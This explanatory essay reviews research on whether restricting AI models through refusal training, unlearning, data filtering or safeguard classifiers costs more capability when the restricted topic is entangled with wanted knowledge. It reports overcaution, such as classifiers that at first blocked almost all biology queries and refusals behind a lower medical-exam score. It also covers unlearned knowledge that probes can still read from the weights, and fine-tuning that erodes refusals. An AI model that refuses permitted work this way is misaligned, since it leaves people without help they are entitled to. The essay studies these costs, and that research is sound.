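# Does the capability cost of restricting an AI model depend on how entangled the restricted topic is?

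## What is being restricted, what is being lost, and what does entangled mean?

Developers often restrict AI models, which means they take steps to stop a model from knowing, saying or helping with a particular thing, such as a private person's life story, a copyrighted novel or a method for making a virus more contagious. Restrictions tend to make a model less useful for other things too. A model that no longer knows how to engineer viruses may do worse on ordinary questions about infection, and one that refuses to help would-be poisoners may also refuse to help a nurse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, lists the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and a model's usefulness among the challenges for policymakers.

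Many researchers expect the capability cost of restricting a topic to depend on its entanglement, the degree to which it shares text, internal representations or uses with what the developer wants to keep. They expect that removing an isolated topic will do little damage to the model's other knowledge, and that the damage will increase with entanglement.

An invented author is near the isolated end of the scale, and virology is near the other. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and then taught these to other models. One of the invented authors is Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. No other text mentions her, so a model that forgot her would seem to lose nothing else. By contrast, vaccine design, infectious disease medicine and a good deal of genetics all draw on virology.

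### Four kinds of restriction

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some restrictions change the weights, some change the text the model learns from, and some change only who gets an answer.

Refusal training is further training that teaches a finished model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI long did this by training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for identical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded like a plan. Under this approach, when a topic has both good and bad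 uses, the people who write the rules have to choose between a blunt rule such as "never answer virology requests" and letting dangerous detail through. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to scoring each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplying the two scores, so a safe partial answer can earn a reward.

Refusal training changes the weights but probably leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps.

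Unlearning also changes the weights, in this case to remove the knowledge itself. The developer picks a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would achieve this, but it is too expensive for almost anyone to do with a large model, so unlearning methods try to approximate it by adjusting the existing model.

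Data filtering removes material on the topic from the training text before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents that contained two or more terms from a list associated with the topic, then used a small classifier to judge the whole text of each flagged document. Their stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. A model trained on the remaining text has no knowledge of the topic to suppress, or at least much less.

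A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as restricted. It does not change the main model's weights or training data. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that passed flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for approved users, has some of those safeguards lifted. The underlying model's weights still contain any capability that the classifiers keep Fable 5 from delivering.

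### Gradient ascent and representation misdirection

Two unlearning methods recur in the experiments on entanglement. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally adjusts the weights to lower the prediction loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct text $y$ after the input $x$. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise that loss on the forget set. The trouble is that it has no natural end. The loss can grow without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show for a simple classifier that each step pushes about as hard on an example the model has already forgotten as on a fresh one. Language models soon produce gibberish under this treatment, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Most versions therefore add a counterweight. The one that Maini and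 colleagues call gradient difference minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set}),$$

so that every push away from the forget set comes with a pull towards good performance on the retain set. A weighted variant also scales the push by the model's confidence in each word, which makes the pressure fade as the forgetting proceeds.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores the model's answers and works on its representations, the lists of numbers with which it encodes an input internally. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. RMU picks one layer of the network. On hazardous text, training drives the representation of each token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) towards a fixed random direction $\mathbf{u}$, stretched by a factor $c$,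 and the later layers can then make little of it. On harmless text, training holds the representation to what it was in the original model. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

$$\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 \ \text{on hazardous text} \;+\; \alpha\, \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2 \ \text{on harmless text},$$

where $M$ is the representation at that layer and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the rest. For the harmless text Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the hazardous material taught the model again what it was supposed to forget. That choice leaves the near neighbours of the topic with little specific protection, and they concede that RMU "unlearns too much" in introductory virology.

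### Lost knowledge and unanswered questions

The word "cost" covers both capability loss and collateral refusals. Capability loss is a fall in knowledge or skill that the developer wanted to keep, as when the model tries to answer a question about measles and gets it wrong. A collateral refusal occurs when a restriction aimed at something else makes the system decline or block a harmless request that the model could have answered well. A developer can undo a collateral refusal by changing what the restriction covers or by approving a user, but restoring lost knowledge requires more training.

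Most ordinary benchmarks mark a refusal as a wrong answer, so their scores don't separate what a model has been restricted from answering from what it can no longer do. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) recorded refusals separately. With refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while its predecessor Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. Fable 5's lower score was due to refusals. It refused 222 questions and got only 36 wrong, so it was correct on 96.6% of those it answered.

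The answered-only score is also biased, because the questions that get past a classifier are not a random sample. If the classifier blocked mostly hard questions, the score would overstate the model's ability. Running the same questions on the same weights with the classifiers off would be a cleaner test, but few outsiders can do that. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers also found some of their prompts rerouted to Opus 4.8, and a score collected that way combines the results of two models.

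A model can also appear to have lost knowledge that it still has. Maini and colleagues tried one baseline method that trains a model to say it does not know the answer when asked about a chosen author. A test that only counts correct answers would register this as successful forgetting, even though the facts about Carmen Montenegro might still be in the weights. Li and colleagues therefore also trained simple probes on the internal representations of their unlearned models to check whether the right answers could still be read from them.

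### Three senses of entanglement

The plainest sense of "entangled" is shared text. The same fact often appears both in a document that must be removed and in documents that may stay. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a publisher who wants a newspaper report on a Tokyo earthquake removed, when Wikipedia describes the same earthquake in other words. The study uses five documents about invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time, and each document has another twelve that appear only there. Unlearning one document should erase its twelve and spare the sixty. The nine methods tested could mostly remove the document's wording, but often could not erase the deeper knowledge without harming what the documents shared.

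Two topics can share internal representations even when they have no sentences in common. If a model encodes them in similar ways, or handles them with the same weights, a change aimed at one will also affect the other. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines entanglement as this shared internal structure. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and proves that the unwanted differences concentrate on retained examples whose representations lie close to the forgotten ones. The proofs are for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model, so they make the mechanism plausible but provide little evidence about its size.

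Even Carmen Montenegro, an invented author whom no other text mentions, has neighbours in this sense, because a question about her books looks just like a question about a real novelist's. Maini and colleagues expected some spillover for this reason, and they tested their models on other invented authors, real authors and general facts, which are progressively further from what they had removed.

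Shared use means that the same answer can serve a vaccine researcher and an attacker. It depends on how people use the knowledge, not on how the network stores it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A more precise method would not help, because even if a developer could remove only the knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, the vaccine maker would still lose it. Li and colleagues faced this problem in chemistry. They wrote questions to measure hazardous chemical knowledge but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the harm to general capabilities.

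Which sense of "entangled" matters depends on the restriction. Filtering removes whole documents, so shared text is the obvious danger. Unlearning edits the weights, so the danger is shared representations. A safeguard classifier cannot reduce the main model's capabilities, however entangled that model's representations are. But it can block the vaccine researcher, either because the request is the same as an attacker's or because it looks the same to the classifier.

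### The hypothesis and its rivals

The claim to test is that, among restrictions of equal strength, those on more entangled topics reduce capability more. Strength must be equal because a method that removes almost nothing will also do almost no damage. Wybitul and colleagues compare models at a fixed level of forgetting, where prediction loss on the forget set has risen by the same amount in each. For refusals and classifiers, the natural measure of strength is the share of dangerous requests that the system stops.

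The claim is false if restricting a more entangled topic does no more damage than restricting an isolated one at matched strength, or if the difference disappears once other causes are equal. It could also be true for capability loss but false for collateral refusals. Testing it requires measuring entanglement separately from the damage. Maini and colleagues inferred "knowledge entanglement" from the fact that performance dropped most on the material closest to the forget set. That is a reasonable reading of their data, but entanglement can't explain the damage if it is defined by it.

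At least four other things could produce the same pattern. One is the size of the topic. Virology is a whole field, while each invented author is covered by only twenty questions. Maini and colleagues removed 1%, 5% and 10% of a set of similar invented authors, and the models lost little capability at 1% but deteriorated badly with the larger sets. But at 1% a statistical test could still easily tell the unlearned models from models that had never seen the authors, so the small removals may have done little damage partly because they did not work.

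Another candidate is frequency, meaning how often a topic appears in the training data. Maini and colleagues are optimistic about forgetting a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, but doubt that it makes sense to speak of forgetting a president or a pop star. Frequency will be hard to separate from entanglement, since a person who appears in a million documents also appears alongside many other topics.

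The unlearning method also matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with a gentler loss, whose effect fades once an example is forgotten. They got reasonable results when removing half of the invented authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. The method may even change the direction of entanglement's effect. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) examines which facts in the forget set survive unlearning. After fine-tuning on substitute text, facts with more connections to others were more likely to survive (average correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). After a form of gradient ascent, they were less likely to survive (−0.14 to −0.25), in all eight combinations of subject and model. These figures cover only the facts meant to be forgotten, so they don't directly measure damage to the model's other knowledge, but they are a reason to be wary of generalising from a single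 method.

The last rival explanation is caution in drawing the boundary, which mainly affects collateral refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Biology had not become any less entangled in those two months, so most of the early blocking must have come from where Anthropic drew the line. But that choice still depended on the topic. Anthropic's reason for the wide margin was that harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart, which is a form of shared use.

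## How is entanglement measured, and why should it raise the cost?

Researchers measure entanglement before restricting the model, so that the measurement doesn't include the damage that entanglement might explain. The two main approaches they have tried are comparing the representations of the examples to be forgotten with those of the examples to be kept, and checking how far two facts depend on the same weights.

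### Distance between representations

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, run every training example through the original model and record its representation $\phi$ just before the output layer. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the forget set $S$ and the retain set $R$ by the distance between them:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i - \mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}(\phi_j - \mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left((\mu_R - \mu)^2 + (\mu_S - \mu)^2\right)}$$

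Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average representations of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data.

Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with one. If the retain set sits at 0 and 2 and the forget set at 8 and 10, their averages are 1 and 9. Every point is 1 away from its set's average, so the two spreads add up to 2. The overall average is 5, which is 4 away from each set's average, so the bottom of the fraction is 4² = 16 and the score is 2/16 = 0.125. If the forget points move to 2 and 4, the spreads stay the same, but the averages are now 1 and 3, each 1 away from the overall average of 2. The bottom of the fraction falls to 1² = 1 and the score rises to 2.

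Scores on real data are much higher. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement, and found that unlearning went worse as the score rose. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they scored about 964, 2,831 and 3,877. Even the lowest-scoring set is thoroughly mixed in with the rest of the data by the standard of the toy example. The "low" set on CIFAR-100 scored close to the "medium" set on CIFAR-10, so there is no fixed score above which a topic counts as entangled. The score can rank forget sets within one model and one dataset, but probably not much more.

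The score can also mislead because it compares averages. If the retain points sit at 0 and 10 and the forget points at 4 and 6, both sets average 5 and the score is infinite, even though every forget point is at least 4 away from the nearest retain point. The toy sets that shared a point at 2 scored only 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked their sets with a measure that compares whole distributions, and the results agreed with the scores.

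For a topic like virology, the choice of retain set is a bigger difficulty. If the retain set is mostly about cookery and football, a few documents on introductory virology will hardly change its average. The entanglement score could then be low even though those few documents are the ones at risk.

### Gradient similarity

The second approach starts from the weights. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare the gradients of two facts $x$ and $y$, each a question $q$ with an answer $a$:

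$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A value of 1 means that the same small change to the weights is the best way to raise both probabilities. At 0, the best change for one fact leaves the other where it was, and at −1 it lowers the other as fast as possible.

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a finished model. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for instance, the model's answer about which language he speaks should change to Arabic. Editing methods usually get the edited fact right more than 90% of the time, but struggle to get even half of these related facts right. In the language models GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, GradSim was a good predictor of which related facts changed correctly, with a correlation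 as high as 0.85.

The failures suggest that changes spread according to how the model stores facts, which may have little to do with how those facts are logically related. After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. In Baichuan, a model trained in Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were almost unrelated, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other. So a person's sense of which topics are related may be a poor guide to what a restriction will damage.

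The 0.85 correlation, however, is for facts that should change. A restriction's capability cost comes from changes to facts that should stay the same, and Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for two groups of such facts. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to wanted changes, but it looks more like a failure to predict collateral damage. One possible reason is that they counted rises in the right answer's probability as positive and falls as negative. If similar gradients lead to large rises for some facts and large falls for others, the two could cancel out.

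Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured the size of the change and ignored its direction. They took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three language models, edited one fact in each pair with five different methods, and measured how much the model's output on the other fact changed. GradSim now had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of this change. A simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the two facts' representations at a single middle layer, had a higher correlation of 0.70 to 0.92.

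Those figures are probably somewhat high. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance in a trial edit, which tends to produce stronger correlations than a random sample would. Their layer-by-layer check also gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in their main comparison, though they describe the edits and pairs as the same. But the two measures ranked in the same order for every model and editing method.

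They also mapped the similarities among 11,427 facts and found few signs that the facts were isolated from one another. In the model GPT-J, the fact about where Audrey Hepburn was born had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,222 others. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 different subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. High similarity only suggests possible damage, and part of it may come from the wording, since the facts share 212 sentence templates. Still, the result fits the earlier point that even an invented author like Carmen Montenegro has neighbours.

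*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines wanted changes and unwanted changes, or damage, separately in GPT-J. Averaged over five editing methods, 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Gradient similarity correlated with the wanted changes for most methods, but only weakly with the damage. Damage rose with the similarity of representations and correlated most clearly with how tightly the facts to be preserved were packed together.

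That last result seems to conflict with the entanglement score, because a tightly packed retain set has a small spread and therefore a lower score. Both findings can be right, because Huang and colleagues chose all their preserved facts from the neighbourhood of the edit, where one change can affect a whole cluster, while the retain set of Zhao and colleagues is everything outside the forget set. But two of the measures could rank the same pair of topics in opposite orders, so they aren't interchangeable. All three editing studies are also correlational, and they replace facts, whereas a restriction would remove them.

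### Why a push on one example moves another

There is a simple reason to expect overlap to spread damage, and it is easiest to see in a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying an example's representation $x$ by the weights $\theta$. Let $r_f$ be the model's error on an example $x_f$ that the developer wants to remove. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ makes that error worse by changing the weights to

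$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + 2\eta\, r_f\, x_f.$$

The model's prediction for a retained example $x_q$ then changes by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \cdot x_q - \theta \cdot x_q = 2\eta\, r_f\, \langle x_q, x_f \rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle$ is the overlap between the two representations. The retained prediction changes in proportion to this overlap, so it doesn't change if the representations are perpendicular. If they do overlap, it changes even when the two examples have little to do with each other in the world.

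In a neural network the same holds approximately for a small step. The loss on the retained example changes by about $\eta\, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_f$, which is the step size times the inner product of the two loss gradients. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between those gradients. In the linear model an example's gradient is its representation multiplied by its error, so the two kinds of measure agree except for the sign. In a deep network they can disagree, as the editing results show.

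The argument also covers collateral refusals if the predicted number is replaced with a score for the model's tendency to refuse. A training step that raises this score on a request for a poison recipe also raises it on a nurse's question about a toxic dose, in proportion to how much the two requests overlap.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* works out what happens over many steps. The theorem concerns linear regression with more examples than dimensions. The examples are independent draws from a normal distribution, and their labels follow a true linear rule plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The developer deletes one example and runs $T$ steps of gradient ascent on it. The comparison is with a model retrained without that example, and the expected excess loss on a retained example is

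$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2 \left( \frac{(1 + 2\eta \lVert x_f \rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f \rVert^2} \right)^2 \sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows.

The proof tracks the errors on the deleted and retained examples at each step. Each step multiplies the deleted example's error by $1 + 2\eta \lVert x_f \rVert^2$, so that error grows exponentially. It also adds a share of that error, proportional to the overlap, to the retained example's error. After $T$ steps, the retained example's error is its original error plus a multiple of the deleted example's original error. The loss is the square of this sum. With a lot of data, the two original errors are almost uncorrelated, so the cross term averages out and the excess loss is the square of the added part. The excess loss is therefore proportional to the square of the overlap, and an example with half the overlap has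 a quarter of the excess loss.

The large bracket depends only on the deleted example and on how strongly the developer applies the deletion, and it can easily outweigh the overlap. With representations of length 1 and a step size of 0.05, the squared bracket is about 2.5 after ten steps and about 33 after twenty. A retained example with an overlap of only 0.3 is therefore damaged more after twenty steps (0.09 × 33, or about 3) than an exact duplicate of the deleted example is after ten. Comparing topics restricted at unequal strengths could therefore wrongly suggest that more entanglement leads to less damage.

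Retraining without the deleted example, by contrast, hardly affects the retained one. The proof shows that the expected loss on the retained example changes by an amount that shrinks with the square of the dataset's size, even if the two examples are close neighbours. So in this model, almost all of the harm to the retained example comes from using gradient ascent as a substitute for retraining, rather than from the missing data. It's doubtful that this carries over to whole topics. A model that has never read any virology might well be worse at immunology, and the proof covers only the deletion of one example among many.

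The theorem also assumes fixed representations, whereas unlearning a neural network changes them. The paper's evidence on networks comes from image classifiers. In one illustration, a classifier trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits unlearns the digit 9, either through gradient ascent or through training on random labels for the 9s. With both methods, the digits whose representations were closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to a retrained network. This pattern covers only the nine remaining digits, but it matches the theory's prediction.

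A second experiment deleted half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all the retained pictures was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for a retrained network. On the retained couches alone, it was 66.6%, compared with 99.7%. Accuracy on the deleted couches was 68.6%, so gradient ascent had affected the two groups of couches about equally. An average over a broad benchmark would have hidden nearly all of the damage to the retained couches.

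Further training on the retain set repairs only part of the damage. In the logistic regression version of the theory, it corrects the model's predictions on the retained training examples, but predictions on new examples that overlap with the forget set can stay wrong. The damage also depends on which labels replace the deleted ones. With random labels, even combined with training on the retain set, accuracy on the retained couches ended 11 points below the retrained network's. When the labels came from a small network trained on the most similar retained pictures, the gap was 2 points. The same overlap can therefore lead to a large or fairly small loss of accuracy, depending on the method.

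### The geometry of the alignment tax

Gradient ascent pushes a model directly away from what it is meant to remove, regardless of what else that affects. A more careful method could choose a direction that does less damage to other capabilities. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) works out how much capability a perfectly careful method could preserve. The alignment tax is the capability lost when a model is trained to be safer or better behaved.

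Young considers the model's representation at a single layer and assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in it, a unit vector $v^*$. Each capability also has a direction, $c$, in which moving the representation improves that capability fastest. Safety training shifts the representation by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $B$. This limit stands in for the penalty that developers commonly use to keep a model close to its original version. The safety gain is $\Delta_S = \langle v^*, \delta \rangle$ and the change in capability is $\Delta_C = \langle c, \delta \rangle$.

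The tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of $v^*$ that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. It runs from 0, when safety is perpendicular to every capability, to 1, when it lies entirely among them. For a single capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, $\tau = \cos^2 \alpha$, and the best safety gain available for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

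Setting $\Delta_C = 0$ gives the gain that costs nothing. With several capabilities, all of them held fixed, it is

$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1 - \tau}.$$

The part of $v^*$ that overlaps with capabilities has length $\sqrt{\tau}$, so by Pythagoras' theorem the part that doesn't has length $\sqrt{1 - \tau}$. A careful method moves only along the second part.

The square root helps developers. At $\tau = 0.25$, they can get 87% of the maximum gain without losing capability. Even at $\tau = 0.81$, where nine tenths of the length of $v^*$ lies among the capabilities, they can get 44% without losing capability.

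Because $\tau$ is a square, it can't alone show whether safety and a capability point in the same direction or in opposite directions. If they point the same way, with $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so a gain in one is a gain in the other. Young allows for this kind of "negative tax", where improving a capability helps safety, but still describes $\alpha = 0$ as the case where safety sacrifices the most capability. That loss actually occurs when the two point in opposite directions, which is naturally the case when a topic is restricted. If skill at vaccine design overlaps with skill at making viruses more dangerous, then moving away from the second also moves away from the first.

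The table shows the high-loss case for one capability, computed from Young's formula. The left column is the capability given up, as a share of the budget $B$. The other columns give the best restriction available for that loss, as a share of the maximum.

| Capability given up | Restriction at τ = 0.25 | Restriction at τ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 69% |
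| 0.5 | 100% | 83% |
| 0.9 | no further gain | 100% |

At $\tau = 0.25$, a method that pushes straight towards the restriction loses 0.5 of the budget in capability. Settling for 87% of the maximum effect would avoid that loss entirely, so capability loss need not be proportional to overlap. If a developer needs only 40% of the maximum effect, both topics in the table can be restricted without losing capability, and an experiment at that strength would find no difference between them. A difference appears above 44%. It is widest at about 87%, where restricting the less entangled topic still causes no loss and restricting the other loses 0.56 of the budget. At full effect, the losses are 0.5 and 0.9. A null result from a gentle restriction is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

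Whether 87% is enough depends on the hazard. It might be plenty for a model that should swear less, but far too little if the remaining 13% is enough to help someone make a pathogen. The theory also measures how far a representation moves, not whether the model has lost the knowledge.

### Overlap that a larger model might lose

Young divides overlap into two kinds and expects only one to persist in larger models. Intrinsic overlap comes from the data and the tasks themselves, so a bigger model wouldn't remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what a reader believes and anticipating objections. Chemistry and the synthesis of dangerous compounds are another likely case. Intrinsic overlap resembles the shared use described in the previous section.

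The other kind arises because language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features can't all be perpendicular to one another. If their directions in a $d$-dimensional representation are random, two of them have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so protecting $m'$ unrelated capabilities adds about $m'/d$ to the tax rate. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,048 such capabilities, the increase is 0.5, which leaves 71% of the maximum gain free. Doubling the dimensions halves the increase to 0.25 and leaves 87% free.

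This works only if the number of capabilities worth protecting grows more slowly than the model. If the number of capabilities and the number of dimensions both double, the rate stays at 0.5, as Young acknowledges. Larger models tend to be good at more things, and their developers presumably want to keep all of those abilities.

Real overlap also probably doesn't look much like random packing. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of GPT-J's representations, typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016. Baser and colleagues found over a thousand facts with a similarity above 0.7 to a single fact about Audrey Hepburn. Raw similarities overstate the overlap between individual features because they include whatever all of a model's representations have in common, but a gap that large suggests most of the overlap comes from what the model has learned. Young notes that real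 models learn structured representations, and presents the rate of decline as conditional on the packing assumption.

### How well the assumptions hold

Young reports no experiment, but shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier results on safety training and acknowledges that any similar model would fit them too. Young also seems wrong to treat the small capability losses from a projection method, which changes the model only in directions perpendicular to known capabilities, as a sign that $\tau$ is small in current models. Under Young's formula, a perfect projection causes no capability loss at any $\tau$. A high $\tau$ would instead show up as a smaller gain in safety.

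The paper makes four testable predictions. The most useful here is that the angles between the safety direction and each capability's direction, measured before safety training, should predict which capabilities the training will harm most. To test this, a researcher would find these directions, compute a tax rate for each capability, train the model, and compare the ranking of tax rates with the ranking of actual losses. Measuring the tax rates in a family of models of different sizes would show whether they fall or level off as models grow.

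The theory's first assumption is that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions. Young cites good evidence for this in the case of refusal, which seems to depend on roughly one direction. But restricting a topic requires finer distinctions. Young concedes that separating a chemistry student's homework from a synthesis route may take more dimensions, in which case a single angle can't describe the trade-off.

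The second assumption is that changes are small. The directions may change once the model is far enough from the original. Springer, Lee and colleagues study this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), but in the reverse case, where further training on harmless material such as maths problems weakens a model's refusals. This is surprising because safe behaviour seems to depend on a small number of directions among billions of weights, and a random update would almost entirely miss them.

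Springer and colleagues prove that an update can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still bend towards them. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task at the start, then after a training time $t$ the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term is the initial direction, which may be harmless. The second reflects how the gradient changes as the weights move, and it may be harmful. When only the second is harmful, drift into the sensitive directions grows with $t^2$ and the damage with the square of the drift, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by about 16. The proof isn't specific to refusals, so it should also apply to a restriction that begins by avoiding medical knowledge and later drifts into it. Young's gain would then come without capability loss only at first. Some projection methods try to allow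 for this drift, such as the one in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which regularly re-estimates the directions it protects.

The experiments of Springer and colleagues give stronger evidence for the importance of overlap than for the bending. They trained two small language models on seven datasets and measured how much the total change in the weights overlapped with the safety-sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap separated the datasets that badly damaged safety from those that did less harm, with one exception. When they used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights, they found no clear relationship between overlap and damage. They did not compute the second term above because it would have taken too much compute. Their overlap score also requires the finished update, so a developer would have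 to run the training before finding out whether it was risky.

The third assumption is that analyzing one layer is enough. Young applies the theory to each layer separately and doesn't model how a shift at one layer passes through the next. But the choice of layer matters in practice. Baser and colleagues found that similarity predicted disturbance best around the layers where earlier work had located factual knowledge, so a topic could look isolated at one layer and entangled at another.

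Young also represents training by one average shift, the same for every input, and this simplification may matter more for restrictions than the others. Many restrictions are designed to affect different inputs differently. RMU, for example, shifts representations on hazardous text and holds them in place on harmless text. If that worked perfectly, a wanted skill could share a direction with a hazardous one and still survive, because representations would shift only on hazardous inputs. The restriction would then be limited by how well the model can separate hazardous inputs from harmless ones. The entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues is a rough measure of that, but Young's angle doesn't capture it.

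## Does changing entanglement alone change the damage?

The knowledge-editing studies were correlational, and facts that lie close together may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as how often they appear in the training text. A better test changes the entanglement while keeping as much else as possible the same. Researchers have done this by changing which examples a model must forget, how it was trained, or how the training text arranges the facts. These experiments all use unlearning, so they measure capability loss, not collateral refusals.

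### Choosing different images to forget

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues kept the model the same and varied which images it had to forget. After training an image classifier, they measured how far each training image's representation was from the average representation and sorted the images by distance. The 3,000 farthest images formed the low-entanglement forget set. Sets of 3,000 images closer to the average had medium and high entanglement, which they confirmed with the entanglement score.

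They compared each unlearned network with one retrained without the forget set, measuring the gap in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. They subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the three results, so a perfect match scores 1. They ran eight unlearning algorithms on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and six on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Every algorithm scored lower on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement set, in all four combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, for example, the score for a form of gradient difference fell from 0.941 to 0.800, and the score for training on random labels fell from 0.767 to 0.443.

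But the score also falls for a network that has unlearned nothing. On CIFAR-10, the original network scored 0.944 with the low-entanglement set and 0.759 with the high-entanglement set. It had lost no capability, so the drop reflects how much there was to forget rather than damage. The retrained network, which is the target, had never seen the forget images but classified 95% of the low-entanglement set and 77% of the high-entanglement set correctly. The original network got 100% of both, so it was further from the target on the high-entanglement set.

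Those percentages also suggest that choosing images by distance from the centre changed how typical they were, since the distant images were the easy ones. Each class probably forms a cluster away from the overall average, and images near the average look a little like several classes. A network has to memorise such images individually. Zhao and colleagues measured memorisation as how much less likely a network is to classify an image correctly when that image is left out of training. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.084 in the low-entanglement set, 0.134 in the medium one and 0.390 in the high one. In a separate experiment, they found that most unlearning algorithms did worse on more heavily memorised images. The highly entangled images may therefore have been harder to unlearn partly because the network had memorised them.

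Zhao and colleagues argue that entanglement and memorisation are distinct. Each of their entanglement sets contains images from across the full range of memorisation, and when they sorted the images by memorisation instead, the most memorised set had the lowest entanglement score. This is good evidence that a set can be high in one property and low in the other, but the two rose together in the sets meant to test entanglement.

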